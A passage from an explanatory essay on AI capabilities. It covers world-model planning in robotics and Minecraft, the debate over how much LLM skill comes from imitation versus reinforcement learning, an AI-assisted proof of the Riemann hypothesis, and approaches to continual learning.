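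The same tests give some support to LeCun's argument about pixels. Planning with V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action. Planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action and never succeeded at a pick-and-place task.

### From Paris to a footstep

LeCun's usual example of hierarchical planning is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. At the highest level, the plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport means going down to the street and taking a taxi, and going down to the street means standing up and walking to the door, one step at a time. Nobody could plan the whole trip as footsteps, because even two choices at each step allow more than a million sequences over 20 steps, and no one in the office can predict where the taxi will stop. A higher level should therefore predict further ahead in less detail, and each state it predicts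 should become a goal for the level below.

On its own, the V-JEPA 2 planner failed every pick-and-place attempt when *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gave it only a picture of the finished scene. The arm sometimes has to make moves that take it further from the goal picture, such as going back for the cup, and a planner that tries to get closer at every step won't choose them.

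The researchers added a second, higher-level world model that predicts across longer stretches of movement and compresses each one into four numbers. They trained both models on about 130 hours of robot recordings. The higher-level model plans a rough route to the goal, and the lower-level one plans the arm's movements to the first point on that route. The table compares the two-level planner with the original and with three controllers that learned by imitation. Two of those controllers, the π models, take written instructions instead of a goal picture.

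| Controller | Moves a cup | Moves a box | Drawer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, one level | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| V-JEPA 2, two levels | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Octo | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| π0-FAST-DROID | 52% | 18% | not tested |
| π0.5-DROID | 68% | 36% | not tested |

The jump from 0% to 70% shows that the second level does something the first can't. The comparison with the π models is less clear because they received their goals in a different form, but the two-level planner matched the better of them on the cup and beat it on the box, with about 1/77 as much training data.

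Both levels of this planner use the same summaries. In LeCun's proposal, each higher level learns its own, more abstract summary, and Zhang and colleagues built this version in October 2026. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze using camera images. A one-level planner succeeded in 18% of attempts, while a three-level planner succeeded in 73% and used less computing.

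The higher levels had kept the robot's position but not the exact pose of its legs, which is hard to predict far ahead because the legs swing back and forth many times while the body moves a short way. Nobody had specified that position mattered more. LeCun hoped for this kind of abstraction, and it seems to have helped, because a three-level planner that used the same summaries at every level did only about half as well.

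But Zhang and colleagues found little of it in two tasks that involved moving objects, where everything changed at about the same rate. In one of those tasks, a third level made the planner worse, probably because the recordings were too short to train it. A fourth level also lowered the success rate in the maze, to 63%.

The levels don't yet span much time. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), which replaces the slow search with a single round of proposals, describes a four-level version whose levels predict 5, 10, 20 and 40 simulator steps ahead, so the top level predicts only eight times as far ahead as the bottom one. If each level doubled the reach of the one below, going from a one-second footstep to a ten-hour journey would take about 15 levels above the first. Designers could choose bigger jumps between levels, but no one has shown that the learning still works with them.

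Learned hierarchical planning on a real robot has reached two levels, with the upper level trained on stretches of up to four seconds. Zhang and colleagues also used real robot video, but they only compared their plans with the paths human operators took, and they name control of a physical robot as a next step. LeCun and several of his co-authors on this work belong to AMI Labs, so the work gives a fair idea of how far the company's research had progressed by late 2026.

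They also suggest connecting the highest level to language, so that people could state goals in words. That would suit the Paris example, because an LLM can already write out its upper levels (book a flight, call a taxi). A learned connection from those words down to the footsteps is still missing.

### Practising inside a predicted game

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a program that combines a world model with RL, which is closer to what Byrnes expects. Dreamer 4 learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first learned to predict the next video frames from the player's mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict which situations earned a reward. Finally, it practised by RL inside its own predictions, without playing the real game.

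Dreamer 4 was tested on finding a diamond in Minecraft within an hour, in a world it had never seen. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to do this, because they first have to make a series of better and better tools. In 1,000 attempts, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. An earlier version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had found diamonds without any human recordings, but it practised in the live game for up to 100 million steps.

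Dreamer 4 is the first program to learn to find diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, but the researchers supplied the long plan by prompting it with each subtask in the right order. Its world model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so when a player exploring inside it returns to a place seen earlier, the scene may have changed.

Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer 4 with an agent they built by fine-tuning Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, to imitate the same recordings. The Gemma 3 agent made an iron pickaxe in 11% of attempts. Part of Dreamer 4's lead came from its RL stage, but it was already ahead when both agents had only been trained to imitate. This is direct evidence that learning to predict video can teach an agent useful things that pretraining on text and images doesn't. However, Gemma 3 is a small model, and the result may not hold for the largest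 LLMs.

Another experiment supports LeCun's cake analogy, since the model evidently learned mostly from watching. When the researchers hid the players' actions for all but 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model still predicted the effects of actions almost as well. It kept 85% of the benefit of having all the actions by one measure of image accuracy and 100% by another.

Yet Dreamer 4 departs from two of LeCun's main recommendations, since it generates images and relies on RL to improve. It also runs in real time on a single graphics chip, so generating images needn't be as slow as it was with Cosmos. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey that now covers Dreamer 4, likens the model's training to that of LLMs. Both start with a large transformer that learns from human data, and both then apply RL to what the model generates. Unlike Dreamer 4, an LLM uses the same network to predict the world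 and to choose actions.

### What would have happened otherwise

Byrnes lists reasoning about what might have been as one of the cortex's abilities. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), which LeCun wrote with Balestriero and Varaku, proves that no amount of ordinary experience is enough to give a world model this ability, because the agent never sees two actions tried under the same hidden conditions.

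Suppose a boat steers east and its world model predicts that it will end up 10 metres east. A hidden current carries it 3 metres south as well. Where would it have ended up if it had steered north? The world model predicts 10 metres north, the average over all the currents it has met, and so ignores what the boat has just learned about this one. The paper's method starts from what really happened and adds the predicted difference between the two actions:

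$$\text{estimate} = \text{actual outcome} + (\text{prediction for the alternative} - \text{prediction for the action taken})$$

Each position is given as (metres east, metres north). The boat was at (10, −3), and the predictions were (0, 10) for north and (10, 0) for east. The answer is (0, 7), or 7 metres north.

In four simulators, this correction raised the share of outcome variation the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%, with no new training. The researchers also used the model to look back at each event and choose an action that would have reached the goal. It succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had a perfect simulator but didn't know the actual outcome.

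The method assumes that the action and the disturbance affect the world separately and that little time passes. It can fail when objects collide, or when the disturbance changes how strongly the action works, as with a worn motor. It therefore doesn't cover many of the what-if questions people care about, such as whether a company would have done better with a different product. The proof is still a problem for the idea that prediction alone will produce common sense. People answer what-if questions all the time, so they must be relying on some assumptions about how the world works.

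### Other builders

Richard Sutton presented a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", in 2025. An option is a way of behaving that has its own stopping point, such as walking until you reach a door. The agent would pick out features of its experience that seem worth bringing about, make each one a goal, learn an option that achieves it, and learn to predict where that option leads. It could then plan with whole options instead of single actions. The resulting hierarchy would resemble LeCun's, but it would come from the agent's own experience and reward instead of a library of video. OaK is still a proposal. It needs deep networks that keep learning reliably for as long as they run, and Sutton accepts that nobody has those yet.

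Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's company, is also relying on AI that learns from experience. The best evidence for its approach comes from programs Silver worked on at Google DeepMind, such as MuZero and AlphaProof. Those programs always learned from an exact score, either the result of a game or the output of a proof checker. The company's harder problem will be finding rewards nearly as dependable for work such as running a laboratory, where results come late and can be disputed.

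The Thousand Brains Project grew out of Numenta, a company founded by the neuroscience writer and engineer Jeff Hawkins. The project takes the idea of a uniform cortex very literally. Hawkins thinks that each of the cortex's many small columns learns its own models of whole objects, and that the columns vote on what they are sensing. The project's open-source program, Monty, moves a sensor over an object and stores what it finds at each location, without using a deep network. Its main results so far are in recognising household objects and their orientation, which tests a theory of perception more than a way of planning.

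### Do LLMs already have world models?

Defenders of LLMs reply that these builders are trying to add something LLMs already have. They argue that a network has to model whatever a text describes in order to predict the text well. In an early experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predictions changed to match the new position. This shows that learning to predict sequences can produce a model of what the sequences describe, at least in a small world with exact rules.

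The best recent evidence comes from *FlowBench* (2026), which tests how well models and people can tell from a picture what a scene would be like after something in it moved. On real images, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category. It answered 94.2% of questions about relative position correctly, compared with 87.2% for people, and 85.6% of questions about exact distances, compared with 71.3%. People often answered as if nothing had moved. They were right 84% of the time when the movement didn't affect the answer, but only 68.5% of the time when it did.

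LeCun thinks LLMs lack the ability to predict how a scene will change, so this result is strong evidence against his view. However, people beat all the off-the-shelf models on computer-generated scenes, and the scores are only roughly comparable because people and models answered different sets of questions.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer four versions of each question correctly every time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

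Most of the questions test something other than understanding of the physical world, so this doesn't prove that LLMs lack that understanding. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Both require looking carefully rather than predicting what will happen next. Only 16 of the 544 questions are about everyday physics and common sense, and 8 are about cause and effect. Kelly and colleagues also began with questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

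The results matter for planning because a plan that starts from a misread scene will probably fail, however good the predictions are. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports similar weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. So does *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), in which models often misjudged size and distance or assumed that objects overlapping in a picture were lined up in space. Letting the models work as agents reduced the size and distance errors from 137 to 105, but the alignment errors only from 102 to 101.

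Systems with a separate world model also have trouble with perception. The two-level robot planner's failures were usually near misses or perception errors, such as misjudging depth.

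## How large language models acquire their abilities

In July 2026 Byrnes argued that LLMs owe most of their ability to imitation, and that RL from verifiable rewards makes a comparatively small change at the end, though one worth a great deal to the companies. Developers now put a large share of their computing into this kind of RL, and people often talk as if it were the source of an LLM's skill.

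Where LLMs get their skill affects what to expect from them next. If it comes from imitation, they should do best on subjects people have written a lot about. If it comes from RL, they should do best on problems whose answers a program can check, perhaps even on subjects no human has thought about. Byrnes thinks both conditions matter, and that LLMs are strongest at work that meets both, such as debugging software.

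### How a prediction becomes an action

After pretraining, an LLM generates text using the same probabilities with which it predicts text written by people. It needs no reward or practice to go from predicting to writing. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes calls this the magical transmutation of observations into behaviour.

Byrnes argues that nothing in the brain works this way. A girl who watches her brother skateboard learns to predict how the board will look and sound. To ride it herself, she has to send commands to her muscles, but her predictions don't contain those commands. She also has to want to ride it. He points out that people are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does. In his account, this desire always derives from reward, whereas a pretrained LLM imitates text without wanting anything.

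The shortcut works because text is both what an LLM observes and what it produces. Robots don't have this advantage. V-JEPA 2 was trained on video, but it could control a robot arm only after further training on recordings of a robot arm's movements.

### The bits-of-selection sum

To compare imitation with RL, Byrnes asks how much each raises the chance that a model will succeed at some hard task. He measures the increase in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance. A network with random weights outputs gibberish, so its chance might be $10^{-100}$. Imitation might raise that to 0.1%, and RL might then raise it to 90%:

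$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \text{ bits} \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{10^{-3}} \approx 10 \text{ bits}$$

On these figures, imitation supplies 97% of the selection. Byrnes acknowledges that he made these figures up. In *Foom & Doom 2* he had used a different set, in which the chance of producing a difficult proof starts at $10^{-50}$, reaches 0.1% after pretraining and ends at 30%. That gives about 156 bits for imitation and 8 for everything after it, so imitation supplies 95%. The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, as long as the starting chance is tiny and the pretrained model sometimes succeeds.

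However, the result depends heavily on the starting point. Many of the 322 bits must account for spelling, grammar and staying on topic, which LLMs mastered years ago. Someone who wanted to know where a model's reasoning comes from might start the calculation from fluent text on the right topic, which would make imitation's share smaller. The calculation also doesn't measure usefulness, as Byrnes accepts. Raising a program's success rate from 0.1% to 90% turns something nearly worthless into a product.

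### Why an hour of RL carries so little information

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimated how much a model can learn from each token in pretraining. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token. Once the model can predict text fairly well, the next token is less surprising and provides about 3 bits.

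In reinforcement learning (RL), the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a checker returns a pass or a fail, which is at most one bit of information. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that the model writes about a million tokens before getting that one bit. He concludes that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than pre-training for the same amount of computing.

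The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel splits the comparison into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

Reinforcement learning (RL) gets less information per FLOP (one arithmetic operation) when the model reasons at length, because each attempt takes more computation. It also gets less when the model's success rate is far from 50%. A pass or fail result provides a full bit of information only if the two outcomes are equally likely. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the average result provides only about 0.01 bits, because failure was almost certain. RL therefore learns slowest on the problems the model finds hardest.

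From estimates like these, Byrnes reasons that even if RL took half the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He adds that it would also make about 0.01% of the changes to the weights, unless the learning rates were very different. A reader objected to the claim about weights, because when an attempt succeeds, training raises the probability of every token in it, which could move the weights about as far as ordinary text of the same length. The reader's account of the mechanism seems right to me, and it means that RL can change the network a lot while supplying little information.

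Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that developers can raise the limit for RL by giving partial credit. He also notes that knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board almost never is. He expects the shortage of information to result in narrow abilities, as with DeepMind's early RL programs, which were superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child.

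### Giving the untrained model more attempts

If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, a base model (the network after pretraining, before RL) should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. For example, a model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

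In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Most of the models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion weights. The table shows results for a 7-billion-weight model over the course of RL training on competition mathematics.

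| Stage of training | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of RL | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL made the model about four times as likely to solve a practised problem at the first attempt, but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. On 30 problems from a 2024 competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

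Lucky guesses could explain some of this, because answers in that competition are whole numbers below 1,000. So the researchers read the base model's working on the hardest problems it had solved. Five of the six they could judge had at least one valid solution. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained with RL for longer and reported tasks that the trained model could solve but the base model failed at every attempt. Byrnes is open to this but doesn't think they proved it. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. If RL raises that to 95%, the chance of finishing changes enormously:

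$$0.1^{20} = 10^{-20} \qquad\qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Nobody could run enough attempts to see the base model succeed, yet RL would only have made familiar steps more dependable.

His explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, because almost any new ability on a long task can be divided into small steps that the base model sometimes took. The explanation also shows why RL matters so much in practice, since most valuable projects are long. Over 20 steps, RL contributes 65 bits instead of 10. Byrnes answers that a random network would also be less likely to succeed on a longer task. If its chance were $10^{-100}$ at each step, imitation would contribute about 6,600 bits, which is still roughly 100 times as much as RL.

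### What the 2026 experiments add

The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* described Yue's and Liu's groups as on opposite sides. Two other 2026 papers help explain why RL can narrow what a model can do.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) examines how training can make a model lose the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only rarely. Training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If the model has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time, leaving no correct solution to reward. Meanwhile, success on easier problems makes the model's answers less varied overall, and the rare solution may disappear before training rewards it. Zhou trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model three times and found losses where this account predicts them. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such problems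 reduced the losses.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that another 7-billion-weight model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary RL, the model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the gain didn't show in the overall score. The researchers then changed the training to concentrate on problems the model was still failing. On a 2025 competition, the base model solved 53.3% of the problems within 256 attempts. Ordinary RL lowered that to 46.7%, while the new method raised it to 63.3%.

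So the shrinking range that Yue and colleagues found comes at least partly from how developers run RL, and isn't a fixed limit. But it's less clear that the model learned anything new. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, training can only make those wrong answers less likely, because there is no right answer to learn from. The model could probably already produce the right answers, but very rarely. The results are also somewhat noisy, since the competition has only 30 problems and the improvement over the base model is three problems.

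All of these experiments used fairly small open models. Byrnes himself warns against relying too heavily on these results, because the leading companies have larger models and better RL methods. As a next test, one of his readers suggested giving a 2026 frontier model 1,000 attempts at current problems before it has had any RL.

### Learning when to use a known step

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine base models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, with versions trained to reason at length. From each trained model's internal activity, they identified between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result, going back to an earlier point or setting a smaller goal.

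For each kind of step, the researchers found a pattern of activity that made the base model take it. They then had the base model write the solution, using the RL-trained model to choose which pattern to add and when. This combination closed about 76% of the gap between the base models and the RL-trained ones on mathematics problems, while altering only about 5–12% of the tokens. If RL had taught entirely new kinds of reasoning, the combination should have done little better than the base model alone.

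The same procedure closed only 11% of the gap for models trained by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. The researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model could solve problems that its base model couldn't.

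This is the best evidence for Byrnes's picture, but it comes from a narrow set of models. All four purely RL-trained models came from a single project, Open-Reasoner-Zero. The procedure closed only about 20% of the gap for a ninth model, QwQ-32B, which had learned first from written reasoning and then from RL. Commercial LLMs are probably more like QwQ-32B, since Byrnes believes companies still pay for expert reasoning for their models to imitate.

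The distillation results also don't fit a simple contrast between imitation and RL, because the distilled models learned from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself gone through large-scale RL. Byrnes says that when one company trains a model to imitate reasoning that another company produced with RL, the result should count as RL. By that rule, some of what the distilled models gained should be credited to RL.

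In a narrower study from November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), the findings on arithmetic agree with those of Venhoff and colleagues. RL improved the model's final output without reshaping how the network represents errors in its reasoning.

### Why a few bits can matter so much

Byrnes's critics mostly accept that RL supplies little information, but they deny that this makes it unimportant. One reader contrasted a model's general habits of reasoning with facts such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. The code for a learning method fits in about 500 lines but matters far more than a library full of such facts.

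Millidge develops this reply in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He was puzzled that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining never does. He argues that pretraining provides a lot of information about the wrong goal, since it matters little whether a model can predict one particular word in the middle of a solution. RL provides very little information, but all of it is about whether the task succeeded.

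On this account, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts should work less well than RL, because the signal of success gets lost among thousands of words. Millidge says it does work less well. However, *RL in Name Only?* found that a form of repeated fine-tuning that used both failed and successful attempts matched a standard RL method on school mathematics and number puzzles, using Qwen and Llama models. Perhaps the information about success and failure matters more than the particular RL method.

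Millidge agrees with Byrnes that RL couldn't teach a network English from nothing. He thinks it can make small, precise changes to a strong base model. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model first imitates examples of the kind of work that RL will later reward. Without this stage, nearly all the model's attempts during RL would fail, and it would have almost nothing to learn from.

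Another reader asked why companies spend perhaps 20% of their training compute on RL if it is so inefficient. Byrnes replied that RL makes a small change that companies badly want, and that they have no cheaper way to get it unless they can copy a better model. Pretraining also has diminishing returns, so the next dollar may improve a model more if spent on RL, even if the average dollar did more in pretraining.

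The spending shows that RL is worth its price today, but not how much more it can improve models. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it takes 10,000 times more RL to match the gain from letting a model do 100 times more reasoning when it answers. He thinks the early gains came quickly because companies started with so little RL. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is too little data on RL scaling to be sure.

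### Mathematics as a test of the ceiling

A system trained to imitate humans can do things no human has done, though people sometimes argue otherwise. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

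Few people expected it so soon. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Claude had tried more than 600 approaches to the hypothesis over the summer without success. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) still rated AI models well below experienced academic mathematicians. In October, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis together by 2050.

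Byrnes, by contrast, argued in July that LLMs absorb what people have built and then adjust it a little, rather than building whole fields. He compared a teenager in her first number theory class with the same person many years later, when she understands some of the most advanced mathematics and her notes would mean nothing to her younger self. Mathematicians as a group took about 200 years to create the ideas she learned. RL can sometimes do something comparable, since AlphaZero went beyond centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs.

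Alpöge's account of the proof, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, partly supports this. The proof derives from Stepanov's argument for a version of the problem in function fields, where the objects behave more like polynomials than whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times a function reaches zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem.

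From there Claude made dozens of suggestions that astonished the expert, who had dreamed of solving the problem since college. A chain of operations called theta lifts served as the substitute for multiplicity, and Claude proposed using $\sqrt{X}$ links for a sum of length $X$. Humans supplied the initial ideas and chose the direction, but the expert says Claude far outpaced him near the end, so it did more than make small adjustments.

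Byrnes also can't play down this proof, as he did earlier results, by saying that mathematicians can quickly understand it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that he didn't yet understand it. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute expected that understanding it would be slow and difficult. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

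But a proof can be hard to read without containing many new concepts. Alpöge expects others to simplify the Riemann proof massively, perhaps very soon. The computer scientist Henry Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, also found a shorter AI proof hard to read. After pages of routine preparation, it presented the crucial step, a particular use of a known kind of transformation, as if it were obvious. Byrnes can call the Riemann proof a very large recombination of human ideas if mathematicians end up explaining it in terms they already had, but his distinction will be hard to defend if they first have to learn a substantial body of new concepts.

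The proof can't show how much imitation and RL each contributed. Mathematics has a vast human literature and answers that a computer can check, so it is the kind of subject in which Byrnes expects LLMs to excel. The proof is much weaker evidence of LLMs' ability at work that has neither, such as running a company for several years.

The proof does invalidate the example Byrnes gave in 2025 of an insight that money might not be able to buy. Since then the price of mathematical insight has fallen sharply. In August OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten problems where the main results hadn't advanced for at least a decade, although Willison (2026) points out that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on and failed to solve.

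Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on anything that people can definitely test, including ways of making better AI. A new learning algorithm is usually harder to test than a proof, because someone has to train a system with it and see what the system can do. But if Byrnes is right that his algorithm would need only a single gaming chip, testing a candidate should take fairly little computing power. LLMs would then be more likely to find the algorithm through automated search than Byrnes allows.

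## Learning after training ends

Pretraining and RL both take place before an LLM reaches its users. Companies normally freeze the model's weights when they release it, so conversations don't change them. Someone who explains a project to the model on Monday has to explain it again on Tuesday, unless the model has kept notes. People, by contrast, get better at a job over months and years. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence.

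### Why companies freeze the weights

The oldest reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network abruptly loses old skills as it learns new ones. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* mentions some evidence that larger LLMs forget more. A network with two weights is enough to show the cause. Suppose its output is

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

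and it has learned to answer 2 to the input (1, 1), with both weights at 1. Its developers now train it only to answer 3 to the input (1, 0). The second weight has no effect on this answer, so training leaves it at 1 and raises the first weight to 3. The network then answers 4 to the old input. Weights of 3 and −1 would have given both answers correctly, but training on the new example alone gave no reason to find them. Developers who update a model therefore mix old examples in with the new ones.

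Companies usually keep a model's weights fixed after release for other reasons too. A day's work provides very little data to train on. Companies save money when thousands of users share one set of weights, because the chips can process their requests together. A model that learned from all its users would also learn from people trying to corrupt it, and the safety tests from before its release might no longer apply.

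### What companies use instead

The context window is the text a model can take into account at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 300 pages, and several models accept a million tokens or more. Within it, an LLM can pick up a writing style or a new notation from a few examples. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel says that when he co-writes with an LLM, its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he has rewritten them it starts making good suggestions. When the session ends, it loses everything it picked up. Epoch AI estimates that context windows grow 30-fold a year, though very long ones will stay slow and expensive without better hardware and algorithms.

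Written notes last longer. ChatGPT and Claude store short memories about a user and insert them into later conversations, and coding agents read a file of instructions at the start of each session. A model can also search a database for relevant passages, which developers call retrieval. When the context window fills up, many agents write a summary and continue from it, which is called compaction. Summaries leave things out, and Patel complained that Claude Code would undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it because the summary didn't include the reason for the change.

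The third option is to change a few weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a layer's grid of weights $W$ and adds the product of two much thinner grids:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they contain only 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way. The method works for small adjustments, but so few added weights can't hold a large set of new skills.

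### Copying a learner's moves

Byrnes thinks people who work on LLMs see the problem too narrowly, because they worry about a model losing track of information when the harder part is building new knowledge. In his example, a teenager who studies number theory for years couldn't have skipped that work by reading the notes she would later write.

Byrnes argued in 2026 that training an LLM to imitate text by people who were learning can't give it their ability to learn. His thought experiment uses a deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learns Atari games by RL. The network starts playing Breakout with random weights and improves over a million rounds of training. A transformer is trained on all of this play to predict each next move. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play by making the moves it predicts.

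The transformer might play as well as the Q-network did at any stage included in the transformer's training data. Byrnes asks whether it would keep improving over another 10 million moves and find strategies that were not in that data. A Q-network can do that because its learning rule keeps changing its weights. The transformer's weights would stay fixed, so it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes using only the temporary activity that the game so far produces in the network.

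An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and would eventually find the Q-network's learning rule. Training a transformer searches only among transformers and ends with whichever predicts the moves best. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run it, and that a system doing so is no longer just imitating.

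Some researchers say they have already done what Byrnes rules out. They train a transformer on another program's whole learning history, and the transformer then improves faster than that program did. Byrnes compares this to watching a friend take an hour to beat the boss in a video game. A viewer who can then do it in five minutes has learned how to beat that boss, but nothing about how to learn. A better experiment would cut off the recordings while the original program was still mediocre and check whether the transformer surpassed it. He has found no paper that reports this.

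One of Byrnes's readers found a very small counterexample. The reader trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from step to step, to imitate a simple rule for choosing among slot machines. Training covered 50 choices, but the network was still learning successfully at the 100th. So imitation can copy a learning process that is simple enough. Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network with a huge memory could in principle copy any learner, but he doubts that training would ever produce one at a useful scale.

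Byrnes has a separate thought experiment for LLMs, in which developers remove every trace of linear algebra from the training text, train a model, and then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not build on the subject. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to build one idea on another before it produces a token. It then starts again on the next token with the same weights. A student would be just as lost at first, but her brain would change as she studied.

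A critic replied that the model could write down what it had worked out in words that its early layers could use immediately, which is how long written reasoning already gets around the limit on layers. Byrnes answered that the notes would just add to the textbooks, which already contain good explanations. That answer seems too quick, since RL could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own network. But the critic agreed that current models would fail, and Byrnes says nobody has tried the experiment. The critic also doubted that automating AI research requires this much new learning, because fields such as statistics and machine learning already have well-developed concepts.

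### Are good notes enough?

Most jobs don't require anyone to invent linear algebra. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that for most practical purposes, long contexts and well-written notes can replace weight updates. After each task, the model would write a few short memories to keep in its context permanently, along with detailed documentation to look up when needed. Suppose it has a window of a million tokens, reserves half for the task at hand, and does ten tasks a day that each add 1,000 tokens of memories. The space lasts

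$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}$$

By then the company may have released a better model, which would receive the notes and compress them. These numbers are illustrative, and most memories could be much shorter.

Models have been poor at this partly because writing good notes is hard. The model has to identify which of its information a fresh copy would lack. The essay suggests training this skill directly with RL. A model would finish a task and write notes, fresh copies would use them on further tasks, and the reward would depend on how well all of them did, minus a penalty for long notes. About 10% of the further tasks would be unrelated to the first, so that models also learned when to ignore their notes. The proposal is a sketch that its author hadn't tested.

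Even if it worked, the model would gain information more than ability. The essay accepts that real gains in intelligence would come only with each new release. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* objects to counting those releases as continual learning. A company could add successful coding sessions to its training data every month and get very powerful coding agents, but the agents would still depend on the company to do the learning.

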